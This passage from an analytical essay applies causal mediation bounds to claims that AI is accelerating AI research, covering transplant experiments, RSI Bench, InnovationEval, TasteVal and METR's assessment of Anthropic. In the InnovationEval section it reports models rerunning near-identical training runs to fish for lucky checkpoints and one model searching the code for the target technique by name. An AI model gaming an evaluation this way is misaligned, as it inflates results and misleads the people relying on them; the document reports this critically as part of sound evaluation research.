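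These bounds can be wrong if the assumed direction of the interaction is wrong. In the *Hyperagents* transfer experiment, the median score was 0.63 with both transferred agents, 0.62 with only the transferred meta agent and zero with neither. An analyst who had only these three scores and assumed a positive interaction would have concluded that the transferred task agent alone added at most 0.01, but the measured median with that agent alone was 0.10.

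### Partial transplants

Restoring only some of the old improver can also narrow the bounds. Suppose an engineer puts the old prompts and acceptance rule back into the modified system but can't restore the old model weights, and the score falls from 0.60 to 0.54. If restoring the rest of the old improver could not raise the score, then *h* ≤ 0.54. The direct effect is therefore at most 0.14 and the indirect effect at least 0.06, which is the first evidence in the example that the improver contributed anything.

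The same reasoning can also give a lower bound on *h*. Suppose the old improver can run with part of the new artifact, such as the new data-loading code without the new model design, and this system scores 0.45. If adding the rest of the new artifact could not lower the score, then *h* ≥ 0.45. Together, the two partial transplants put the direct effect between 0.05 and 0.14.

Both steps assume that the score from a half-finished exchange falls between the scores from the two complete ones, which isn't always true. For example, the new search code might make many small improvements, while the old acceptance rule rejects any gain below a high threshold. A system combining them would accept almost no changes and score 0.54. The old search code makes fewer but larger changes, so it works well with the old rule, and the full hybrid would score 0.57. The direct effect would then be 0.17, which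 is outside the bounds.

An engineer can look for such mismatches by restoring the parts in different orders. If restoring the acceptance rule lowers performance by 0.06 with the new search code but has no effect with the old search code, the two are adapted to each other and the engineer should move them together. With shared weights, this check covers only the parts that can move, so nobody can test whether the old weights would have suited the old prompts better than the new weights do.

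### When some transplants fail

Suppose an evaluator forks many checkpoints, and 20% of the transplants fail for reasons unrelated to the new artifact while the other 80% average 0.50. Discarding the failures and reporting a direct effect of 0.10 assumes that the failed hybrids would also have averaged 0.50 had they worked.

Richardson and colleagues describe a way to avoid the assumption, which is to fill in every missing outcome with the lowest possible value and then with the highest. If a fraction *f* of transplants fail and the rest average *m*, then

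(1 − *f*) × *m* ≤ *h* ≤ (1 − *f*) × *m* + *f*

With *f* = 0.20 and *m* = 0.50, *h* lies between 0.40 and 0.60, and the direct effect lies between 0 and 0.20. If the evaluator already believed that neither part hurts, the transplants have not narrowed the range of the direct effect. With *f* = 0.05, *h* lies between 0.475 and 0.525, and the direct effect between 0.075 and 0.125. On this scale, the width of each range equals the failure rate.

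Additional assumptions can narrow the bounds. Richardson and colleagues give a hypothetical example of 2,000 HIV patients, of whom 1,400 chose to take the drug AZT and 600 declined it. Five hundred died in each group. The worst-case bounds on the drug's effect on the risk of death run from −0.7 to 0.3, so they don't establish whether it helps. But if the patients who chose the drug were no healthier to begin with than those who declined it, the drug reduced the risk by at least 0.48.

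For transplants, it is often reasonable to make a similar assumption, that the failed hybrids would have averaged no more than the successful ones. Transplants are most likely to fail where the new script differs most from the old one, and the old improver would probably have done poorly there anyway. Under this assumption, with a 20% failure rate, the direct effect is between 0 and 0.10.

The evaluator also has two ordinary scores for each checkpoint whose transplant failed, because the unmodified and fully modified copies ran normally. Suppose these copies average 0.40 and 0.60, as at the other checkpoints. If neither part hurts in this group, its hybrids would have averaged between 0.40 and 0.60, and *h* lies between

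0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.48

and

0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.52

The direct effect then lies between 0.08 and 0.12. This range is much narrower than either the transplants or the no-harm assumption could give alone, because the assumption is now needed for only a fifth of the checkpoints.

The estimate of *h* also depends on how crashes are classified. If all the failed transplants were real effects and those systems scored zero, *h* would be 0.40 and the artifact would have no direct effect. If none were real effects and the failures were random, *h* would be 0.50 and the artifact would account for half of the gain. An evaluator should therefore write the rule for classifying crashes before seeing the scores.

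### When the old improver varies from run to run

So far the old improver has been one fixed program. When an outer loop writes it, *h* becomes an average over runs that each receive their own old improver. The simplest published bounds for this problem apply when each run either passes or fails its audit and the improver has two possible states.

The search code has a tabu list in state 1 and none in state 0. Among unmodified runs, 30% are in state 1. Modified runs pass 50% of the time in state 0 and 80% of the time in state 1. Suppose for now that no hidden cause affects both a modified run's state and its chance of passing. Under the cross-world assumption, the mediation formula gives a hybrid pass rate of 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.59.

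Suppose we drop that assumption and consider 100 runs. Without the modification, 70 of them would have had no list. With the new script and no list, 50 of the 100 would pass. The number of passing runs among the 70 could be anywhere from 20 to 50, because at most 30 can be among the other runs. The same reasoning applies to the 30 runs that would have had a list.

| Improver without the modification | Runs | Fewest that pass | Most that pass |
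|---|---|---|---|
| No tabu list | 70 | 70 + 50 − 100 = 20 | 50 |
| Tabu list | 30 | 30 + 80 − 100 = 10 | 30 |
| All runs | 100 | 30 | 80 |

The hybrid pass rate therefore lies between 0.30 and 0.80. James Robins and Thomas Richardson published these bounds in 2010, and Breum and colleagues show that they follow from the Fréchet inequalities, which limit how much two groups of known size can overlap. At the upper end, the old outer loop gives lists only to runs that would pass with one and withholds them from every run that would pass without one. At the lower end, it assigns lists in the way that produces the fewest passes.

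If 40% of unmodified runs pass, the direct effect is 0.19 under the cross-world assumption and between −0.10 and 0.40 without it. The range is wide because the old improvers vary a lot. If only 5% of unmodified runs had a list, the hybrid pass rate would lie between 0.45 and 0.55. If none did, it would be exactly 0.50, because every run would receive the same improver. An evaluator who can't fork the system should therefore record how much its improvers vary between unmodified runs.

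These bounds still assume that modified runs with and without a list are comparable. In 2009, the statistician Arvid Sjölander published bounds that drop this assumption too and require only random assignment of the modification. Suppose a third of modified runs have a list, so that 60% of all modified runs pass. About 33 of every 100 modified runs then pass without a list. Seventy of the 100 would also have had no list without the modification, so at least 3 of the 33 must be among those 70, and their hybrids must pass. By the same argument, at least 3 hybrids must fail. The rest could all pass or all fail, so the hybrid pass rate could be anything from 0.03 to 0.97.

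| Assumptions | Hybrid pass rate | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of the modification | 0.03 to 0.97 | −0.37 to 0.57 |
| The same, and no hidden common causes among runs of the same version | 0.30 to 0.80 | −0.10 to 0.40 |
| The same, and the cross-world assumption | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Random assignment, and no harm in any run | 0.57 to 0.60 | 0.17 to 0.20 |

Sjölander also derived bounds for the case in which no step ever does harm, and the last row uses them. They assume that the modification never removes a tabu list, and that neither the modification nor the list ever turns a pass into a failure when the other stays fixed. Lists are 3.3 percentage points more common in modified runs, so under these conditions the modification gave a list to just 3.3% of runs. The indirect effect therefore can't exceed 0.033, and the rest of the gain must be direct.

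For an ordinary upgrade, in which every unmodified run has the old improver and every modified run has the new one, Sjölander's formulas give −0.40 to 0.60 without the no-harm assumption and 0 to 0.20 with it. These match the ranges found earlier by filling in one missing score. The no-harm assumption is therefore much more informative when a modification rarely changes the improver than when it always does.

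The assumption is also demanding because it must hold in each run, not just on average. If the modification removes the list from 20 runs in 100 and adds it to 23, lists become only 3 percentage points more common, but the improver has changed in 43 runs. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) shows that averages can only bound the proportion of cases that a treatment harms along a particular route. Even for the total effect, if the pass rate rises from 40% to 60%, it may be that no run got worse or that every run that used to pass now fails. An evaluator who can fork the system with the same random draws can look for individual runs that lost a list or went from pass to fail.

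### How wide published bounds are

Among the 530 infants in the peanut trial whose skin test was initially negative, 13.7% of those who avoided peanuts developed an allergy, compared with 1.9% of those who ate them. The mediator was whether the ratio of two antibodies was above average at age five. Under the usual mediation formula, 0.066 of the 0.118 difference comes through routes other than this mediator. Without the cross-world assumption, Breum and colleagues find that this part could be anywhere from just below zero to about 0.25. Assuming only random assignment, they find a range of −0.322 to 0.413.

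They recommend reporting the estimate with both ranges, so readers can see what each assumption contributes. They also prove that Sjölander's bounds are never narrower than Robins and Richardson's when there is one mediator with two states. The bounds that require only random assignment are the same for natural and separable effects, so a laboratory can't narrow this range just by describing an update as two separate commits. It has to install the commits separately and measure the result.

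Bounds can be informative even when the mediation formula is wrong. In simulations by Andrews and Didelez, one true direct effect was 0.516 and the formula gave 0.616, but the bounds ran from 0.141 to 1.000 and correctly showed that the effect was positive. For the true effect of −0.055 mentioned earlier, the bounds ran from −0.424 to 0.566, so they did not determine its sign.

The problem is harder when the modification affects what a log records. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) analyses medical data in which the treatment's toxicity corresponds to such a log. Without cross-world assumptions, the bounds were wide and included an indirect effect of zero, however the analysis handled toxicity. Using the toxicity records still narrowed the bounds, so an evaluator should keep the logs even if they aren't enough to determine the split between direct and indirect effects.

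An analyst may also have a rough idea of how strong a hidden cause could be. For such cases, Sjölander and Waernbaum (2024), in *Improved sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator–outcome confounding*, derive bounds on the direct and indirect effects, along with conditions that a hidden cause must satisfy to explain away an apparent effect. For research systems, a limit on the hidden cause's strength would be hard to justify because there are few comparable runs to learn from.

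### Bounds are not confidence intervals

A confidence interval describes uncertainty from having a limited number of runs, while bounds describe what would remain unknown even with unlimited runs. In the example with *h* missing, a million more runs of the old and modified systems would shrink the confidence intervals around 0.40 and 0.60 to almost nothing, but the direct effect could still be anywhere between −0.40 and 0.60.

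Estimated bounds are subject to sampling error, so an analyst has to widen them. Richardson and colleagues describe a method that lowers the lower bound and raises the upper bound, each by a multiple of its standard error. For 95% coverage of the true effect, the multiple is about 1.645 when the bounds are far apart, because the true effect can then be close to only one of them. It rises to the usual 1.96 as the bounds converge. To cover the entire range of possible values with 95% probability, the analyst uses 1.96 however far apart the bounds are.

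Their example is whether a whooping cough vaccine makes the disease less severe in people who would catch it with or without the vaccine. A simple comparison of infected people gives a reduction of 0.31 in the risk of severe disease (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38). But the vaccine also affects who becomes infected, so vaccinated and unvaccinated people who catch the disease may differ in other ways. Allowing for any such difference gives bounds from 0.15 to 0.57, and adding sampling error widens them to between 0.04 and 0.70. The vaccine still appears to reduce severity, but the size of the reduction is much less certain than the simple interval suggested.

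An evaluator with a fixed budget can sometimes narrow the interval more by repairing the transplant procedure than by adding runs. Suppose 20% of transplants fail, so that the estimated bounds on the direct effect are 0 and 0.20, each with a standard error of 0.02. With sampling error, the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.23. Four times as many runs would halve the standard errors but narrow the interval only to between −0.02 and 0.22. If engineers instead repaired the procedure until only 5% of transplants failed, the original number of runs would give an interval from 0.04 to 0.16, which excludes zero.

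## What the split means for claims about automated AI research

Most public claims about automated AI research rest on benchmarks or company records rather than on experiments that transplant an improver. These claims still involve comparing one system with another, and what we can conclude from the comparison depends on which parts of the two systems differ.

### Benchmarks with a common starting point

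RSI Bench is a set of 45 tasks in which an AI agent tries to improve something that already works, such as a selection of training data or a model design. Every agent starts a task from the same baseline and has the same budget of at most 12 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip or the equivalent (Yi and Gosai, 2026, *Introducing RSI Bench*). A hidden test then measures how much of the gap between the baseline and the best possible score the agent has closed. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has gained 63 of the 89 missing points and closed 71% of the gap.

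The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average. No model averaged more than 6.2% on the tasks about pre-training, the first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text.

RSI Bench is a good comparison of improvers because each task fixes the starting artifact, the continuation budget and the audit, and changes only the improver. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 4.8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which came out about a month earlier, so the later model is probably better at improving these baselines.

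The later model's scores don't show that GPT-6 Astra helped to produce a better improver. OpenAI's staff, chips and data also contributed to that model, and its scores would be the same if people had written every line of its training code. The benchmark also doesn't feed the agents' solutions back into the agents, so it has no second round in which a better improver could produce larger gains.

Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet", hypothesizing that it would at least require agents to be proficient at these tasks. The hypothesis is reasonable, but a score measures how good a system is at making improvements, not whether its own work is making it better at them. A system that closed 30% of the gap, used the results to rebuild itself and then closed 33% would be improving recursively, even though it scored lower than a system that closed 80% every month with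 the same machinery.

The pre-training score is also hard to interpret because some tasks count zero loss, meaning perfect prediction, as the best possible score. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so even an ideal recipe would close only part of the gap on such a task, and a human expert with the same 12 hours might close very little.

RSI Bench could serve as the audit in a swap test. A system could rewrite its own prompts and tools while working on 30 of the tasks, and an evaluator could then run the original and rewritten versions on the other 15.

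InnovationEval, from the research organisation Epoch AI, does include a human comparison. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that two models each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a method for post-training, the later stage that refines a model's behaviour. The benchmark to match was SDPO, a technique from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Claude Fable 5 found no improvement. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%.

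Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would eventually score well by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The resulting gain is the inflation that comes from selecting among useless proposals, and the transcripts show that both models recognised it.

Newer models did better, but they had probably learned about SDPO during training. GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest, searched the starting code for the technique by name. Treating Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol as evidence that it is a better improver would repeat the mistake that Chen and colleagues corrected in their classification of SwarmRSI, whose notes contained parts of solutions.

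InnovationEval shows that two strong models could not match one human discovery from the same starting point. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the models, because SDPO is a published success and many human teams use as much compute without finding anything. It also does not measure how much the same models would help a human team, which is how most laboratories use them.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) describes a third benchmark, which replaces only one part of the improver. The tested model designs the experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for every model. Each of the eight tasks allows 40 H100-hours or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever runs out first. The best human expert on each task used 2.3 times as much experimental compute as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

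The benchmark uses the same coding agent for every model, so differences between models can be attributed to experimental judgment. But the result applies to that coding agent. A better one might make judgment less valuable by making bad experiments easy to discard, or more valuable by carrying out ambitious designs correctly.

The trend in TasteVal depends heavily on the outcome measure. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores have kept doubling every 14.6 months. The two trends can coexist when returns diminish. Suppose an expert scores 0.60 after 20 hours and 0.64 after 40, while a model scores 0.64 after 20 hours and 0.66 after 40. The model has a multiplier of two, but its final score is only 3% higher. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether saving compute or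 improving final results matters more before calling the trend an acceleration.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These benchmarks compare improvers but don't measure what made the later ones better. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to determine this for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its staff spent eleven weeks there in the autumn of 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

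The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

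The outcome is a rate of progress, with the old rate set to 1. The treatment is the research help that Anthropic's staff get from its recent models, and the comparison is the same company over the same months with AI help no better than before. If the actual rate is 2, METR's 80% figure implies that the company without better AI help would have progressed at 1.2, because AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1.0.

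The 1.2 is METR's estimate, not an observation. If neither AI nor anything else that changed slowed Anthropic down, the two observed rates are compatible with any value between 1 and 2, and so with an AI share anywhere from zero to 100%. METR chose 1.2 using evidence that outsiders can't examine. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the attribution. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

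METR's judgment still deserves weight, because its staff saw far more than anyone else outside the company. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The rate itself is also uncertain, as is AI's share of the acceleration. If AI supplied 80% of the acceleration, it contributed 0.24 to a true rate of 1.3, or 1.6 to a true rate of 3.

There are several rival explanations. One is a new technique that gives any research staff more to work on. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in several measures of capability that seemed to coincide with the 2024 arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. The benchmarks could also misrepresent the change. METR suggests that the lower estimate for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look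 faster than it was. Finally, Anthropic could have moved existing chips from safety work to capabilities work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between them, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That leaves the compute that runs experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half. The argument uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

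software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labour and Anthropic also doubles its R&D compute, both relative to the old trend. The rate of progress then doubles. The extra labour alone would have multiplied the rate by 2^0.55 = 1.46, and the extra compute alone by 2^0.45 = 1.37. AI therefore accounts for 46% of the acceleration if the analyst adds it first and 63% if the analyst adds it last.

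By Tadepalli's own reasoning, the chips that this calculation treats as a separate cause may instead be a mediator of AI's effect. If Anthropic bought them because AI had made experiments more valuable, neither input would have doubled without AI. AI would then be responsible for the whole acceleration, and the 46% would be a natural direct effect that leaves out the route through compute. If Anthropic would have bought the chips anyway, the range of 46% to 63% is right. Purchase records look the same in either case, so they can't settle the question. Hiring poses the same problem, because a company with more productive researchers may be able to afford more of them.

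The records also leave it unclear whether Anthropic's gain was one-off or continuing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone are consistent with a single step up at Mythos, a larger family of Claude models, and no other change in the rate. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify at that step to human research. The unreleased models in METR's data don't fit a single step alone, but dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, gets a good fit from a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

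The recent trend is about 29 index points a year, which implies an old trend of about 15. If the slope had instead become only 1.63 times as steep, it would give about 25 points a year, and a one-time jump of 4 points would make up the difference in the first year. After two years, the steady trend would have added 58 points, and the slower trend plus the jump would have added 54. The jump would account for 4 of the 14 points gained above the old trend in the first year and none in the second, so most of the acceleration would remain without it.

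Asking researchers how much AI helps them is an easy way to estimate the missing rate. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), participants estimated that AI increased the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by 3 times. METR expected speed to overstate value, since people may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as unimportant. It also gave reasons to doubt the size of the answers. Each respondent has to imagine their own missing potential outcome, a year of work without the tools. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey. It judged that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

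### What a company could test

An engineer can copy Anthropic's code and models but not its staff, who remember last month's failed experiments and can work in only one version of the company at a time. Even a perfect copy would compete with the original for the same chips and customers. Company-level experiments therefore have to vary part of the research process and leave the rest alone.

A laboratory could withhold its newest model from randomly chosen projects for three months and compare their results with the rest. METR has used a similar method with software developers, who do some of their tasks without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that the method was becoming difficult to use. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, even though METR paid $50 an hour. The missing tasks are probably those where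 AI helps most, so METR considers its estimate of AI's benefit a likely lower bound. A laboratory could assign existing projects instead of asking for volunteers, but its researchers could still postpone the difficult parts until they had the model back.

Spillovers between projects are a more serious problem. Suppose each project would produce 10 useful findings if no project had the new model, and 16 if all of them did. If a trial gives the model to only half of the projects, the others can still use the code and results it produces. Projects without access might then produce 12 findings each and projects with access 15, so the trial would measure an effect of 3 findings instead of 6.

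Shared chips can bias the result in the other direction. If chips are the bottleneck, projects with the new model may submit experiments faster and fill the queue. They might produce 12 findings each while the others fall from 10 to 8. The trial would show an effect of 4 findings per project, although the average is still 10 and the company has gained nothing.

Reserving a fixed share of chips for each project removes the second bias. The laboratory can reduce the first by randomizing whole divisions that share little code. It can also measure the spillover by giving the model to a quarter of the projects in some divisions and three-quarters in others, then comparing the projects without access. If those projects do better in divisions where more projects have the model, results are spreading. Both designs are limited by the number of divisions. A laboratory with six suitable divisions has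 only three in each arm, as few as in the AIDE² ignition test. The trial also estimates what the newest model adds beyond its predecessor over one quarter, whereas METR's 80% concerns an acceleration that developed over a year.

Old software is easier to bring back than old working habits. Laboratories can keep earlier model weights and earlier versions of their code, so they can run an old model on the new codebase and a new model on the old one. Suppose each combination gets two weeks and the same compute to improve the company's *algorithmic efficiency*, which is high when training a model of a given capability takes little compute. The new codebase is already twice as efficient as the old one. These invented figures are the further improvements:

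| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old codebase | 4% | 6% |
| New codebase | 2% | 3% |

The new model finds 1.5 times as much improvement as the old one from either starting point, but the remaining improvements are harder to find, so the gain falls from 4% to 3%. Company records would contain only those two figures, and a reader might conclude that the AI had become worse at research.

The comparison on the old codebase needs care, because the new model may have learned in training what the company did next. It would then recall techniques instead of discovering them, as GPT-6 Astra probably did with SDPO. On the new codebase, neither model can remember what comes next, but the old model may need an adapter to work there, and its developers never tuned its prompts for that code.

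People are hard to include in this experiment because researchers who know the new codebase can't forget it. Leaving them out gives a clean comparison of AI agents working alone, but could miss most of the benefit. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, so much of its value at Anthropic presumably comes from helping people.

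### From a better improver to acceleration

Whether a better improver makes progress accelerate depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this through *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ the amount by which it improves per unit of time, and C the capability of the AI models. With human labour and training compute held constant, progress accelerates if

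ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term is the effect of past progress on further progress when AI capability stays the same. The product is the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models find more improvements. If the sum is below 1, percentage growth slows as A rises.

Each elasticity in the condition requires a different comparison. An improver effect, measured by running two models from the same codebase on the same budget, gives evidence about ε(Ȧ, C). Running one model on two codebases gives evidence about ε(Ȧ, A). Neither comparison reveals ε(C, A), which requires measuring how much more capable a model becomes when its developers train it with better algorithms and the same compute.

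In the table, the old model improves the old codebase by 4% and the new codebase by 2%. Since the new codebase is twice as efficient, the absolute improvement is the same, and ε(Ȧ, A) is zero. Suppose the doubling of efficiency is the entire reason the new model is more capable. The core loop then multiplies research output by 1.5 whenever efficiency doubles, so its strength is log 1.5 / log 2, or about 0.58. The sum of these two values is below 1, so growth slows from 4% to 3% even though the new model is 50% better at improving the code. To keep growth at 4%, the new model would have to find twice as much improvement as the old one from the same starting point.

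The same calculation shows why a one-off artifact gain doesn't imply acceleration. If human engineers discover a technique that doubles efficiency overnight, the laboratory keeps the benefit, but with a sum of 0.58 its percentage growth afterwards is a quarter lower than before. The technique would start an acceleration only if it improved later models' research ability enough to outweigh the increased difficulty.

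Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise AI research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents launched, although this figure appears to be rising. The 9% estimate relies on reported gains among engineers, so the true figure is lower if those reports are inflated.

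A doubling of Anthropic's rate doesn't contradict this estimate, because the 15% threshold concerns acceleration without growth in outside inputs, and staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues. However, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

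The effect of a better improver shrinks at each step from labour to discoveries to capabilities. Cotra calculates that if better software doubled the growth of capabilities, discoveries must have come roughly two to three times as fast, since training compute also contributes to capabilities. If labour and experimental compute matter equally for discoveries, labour would have to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra's final guess is about ten times, to allow for discoveries becoming harder. But if experimental compute had also doubled relative to its trend, labour would have to be only 2 to 4.5 times as productive, before that allowance. The same company-level acceleration is therefore compatible with very different improver effects.

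AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. If each needs one unit of compute and AI lets the second run on a tenth as much, the total falls from 2 to 1.1, an overall gain of 1.8 times. Further improvements to the second process cannot raise the overall gain above 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which ends unless AI also improves the first process.

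RSI Bench shows real progress on infrastructure and post-training but little on pre-training. If laboratories see the same pattern, an improver effect measured on infrastructure tasks will overstate how long the acceleration can last. An acceleration could also be limited to skills that are easy to check, such as optimizing code. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and how it relates to wider abilities is uncertain.

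Companies could narrow these uncertainties without revealing their techniques. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, how they divide research spending between staff and different uses of compute, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. Spending data would show how much R&D compute had grown, but not whether AI had caused the growth.

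### Matching evidence to claims

Chen and colleagues propose a reporting standard that gives each kind of claim its own evidence requirement.

| Claim | Evidence required | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better than the first | Audit of both on unused tasks, with an independent grader and equal budgets | Development scores, or a count of accepted changes |
| Gains accumulate | Audit after every retained round, always on the same tasks | Development scores for each round, or one audit at the end |
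| The loop works repeatedly | Audits of two or more independent runs of the full loop | Repeated tests of one finished system |
| The improver got better | Swap test on equal budgets | A better final system, or a frozen-improver comparison alone |
| Improvement compounds | Repeated swap tests with growing gains, and the total cost | Accelerating development scores, or a few successful rounds |

The claims can't be ranked so that each one implies those below it. A later improver can win a swap test even if its own run never accumulated gains, and a loop with a fixed improver can satisfy the first three requirements. Chen and colleagues also ask what the same compute would have achieved without recursion, for example if it had gone to more attempts by the original improver. A claim shouldn't extend beyond the kinds of tasks in the audit.

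The standard has no entry for claims about shares, such as the claim that AI caused 80% of an acceleration. The reasoning in earlier sections suggests a requirement for these. The researcher should report all four scores or, if one is missing, state the assumption that replaces it and give the bounds that remain without it. A reader can check any such claim with four questions:

1. What changed, and what would have happened to it otherwise?
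2. Which of the scores did nobody observe?
3. Which assumption fills the gap?
4. What can the evidence support if that assumption is wrong?

Anthropic's warning threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is a good test case. Cotra explains that the company's safety policy sets two conditions. Capabilities must be progressing, or about to progress, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must be plausibly attributable to AI. Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that it already has.

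Since October 2025, Anthropic's researchers have had new AI models, and the company's staff, chips and techniques have also changed. The unobserved score is the rate the company would have reached if only its staff, chips and techniques had changed. METR's guess puts this score at about 1.2 times the old rate. If AI's share of the increase is below half, as Tadepalli argues, the score is above 1.5 times the old rate. Without either judgment, it could be anywhere from 1 to 2 times the old rate, assuming that nothing slowed the company down.

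That is enough to call it plausible that AI caused most of the acceleration, which is all the attribution condition requires. It isn't enough to predict how far progress would slow if Anthropic stopped using its newest models, and it isn't evidence of compounding.

The condition on speed is hard to judge. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the effect of AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's main estimate has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the data can't distinguish a company just below the threshold from one just above it.

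### Does the source matter for risk?

Someone concerned about safety might object that the danger comes from total progress, whatever its cause. A model that can help with a cyberattack is equally dangerous whether people or AI agents wrote its training code. If capabilities improve twice as fast, developers have half as long to prepare safeguards.

Decisions about an existing model do not require this split, because an evaluator can judge what the model can do without knowing how much of its development to credit to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

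Forecasts depend on where progress came from, because a better improvement process can keep adding to capabilities after a one-off discovery has had its full effect. The time regulators and companies need to prepare may therefore differ even when total progress is the same.

The source of progress also determines which restrictions would work. Tadepalli argues that if R&D compute plays a large role, that favours limiting it. If AI assistance matters more, restricting the use of new models for internal research would slow progress more than limiting compute would. Neither rule would undo a human discovery that a company has already built into its models.

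The effect of restricting AI also depends on when the restriction begins. In the earlier example, AI and extra chips together doubled the rate of progress from 1 to 2. If the company bought the chips because of AI, a rule keeping AI out of its research from the beginning would have left the rate at 1. The same rule introduced today would reduce the rate only to 1.37, because the company would still have the chips.
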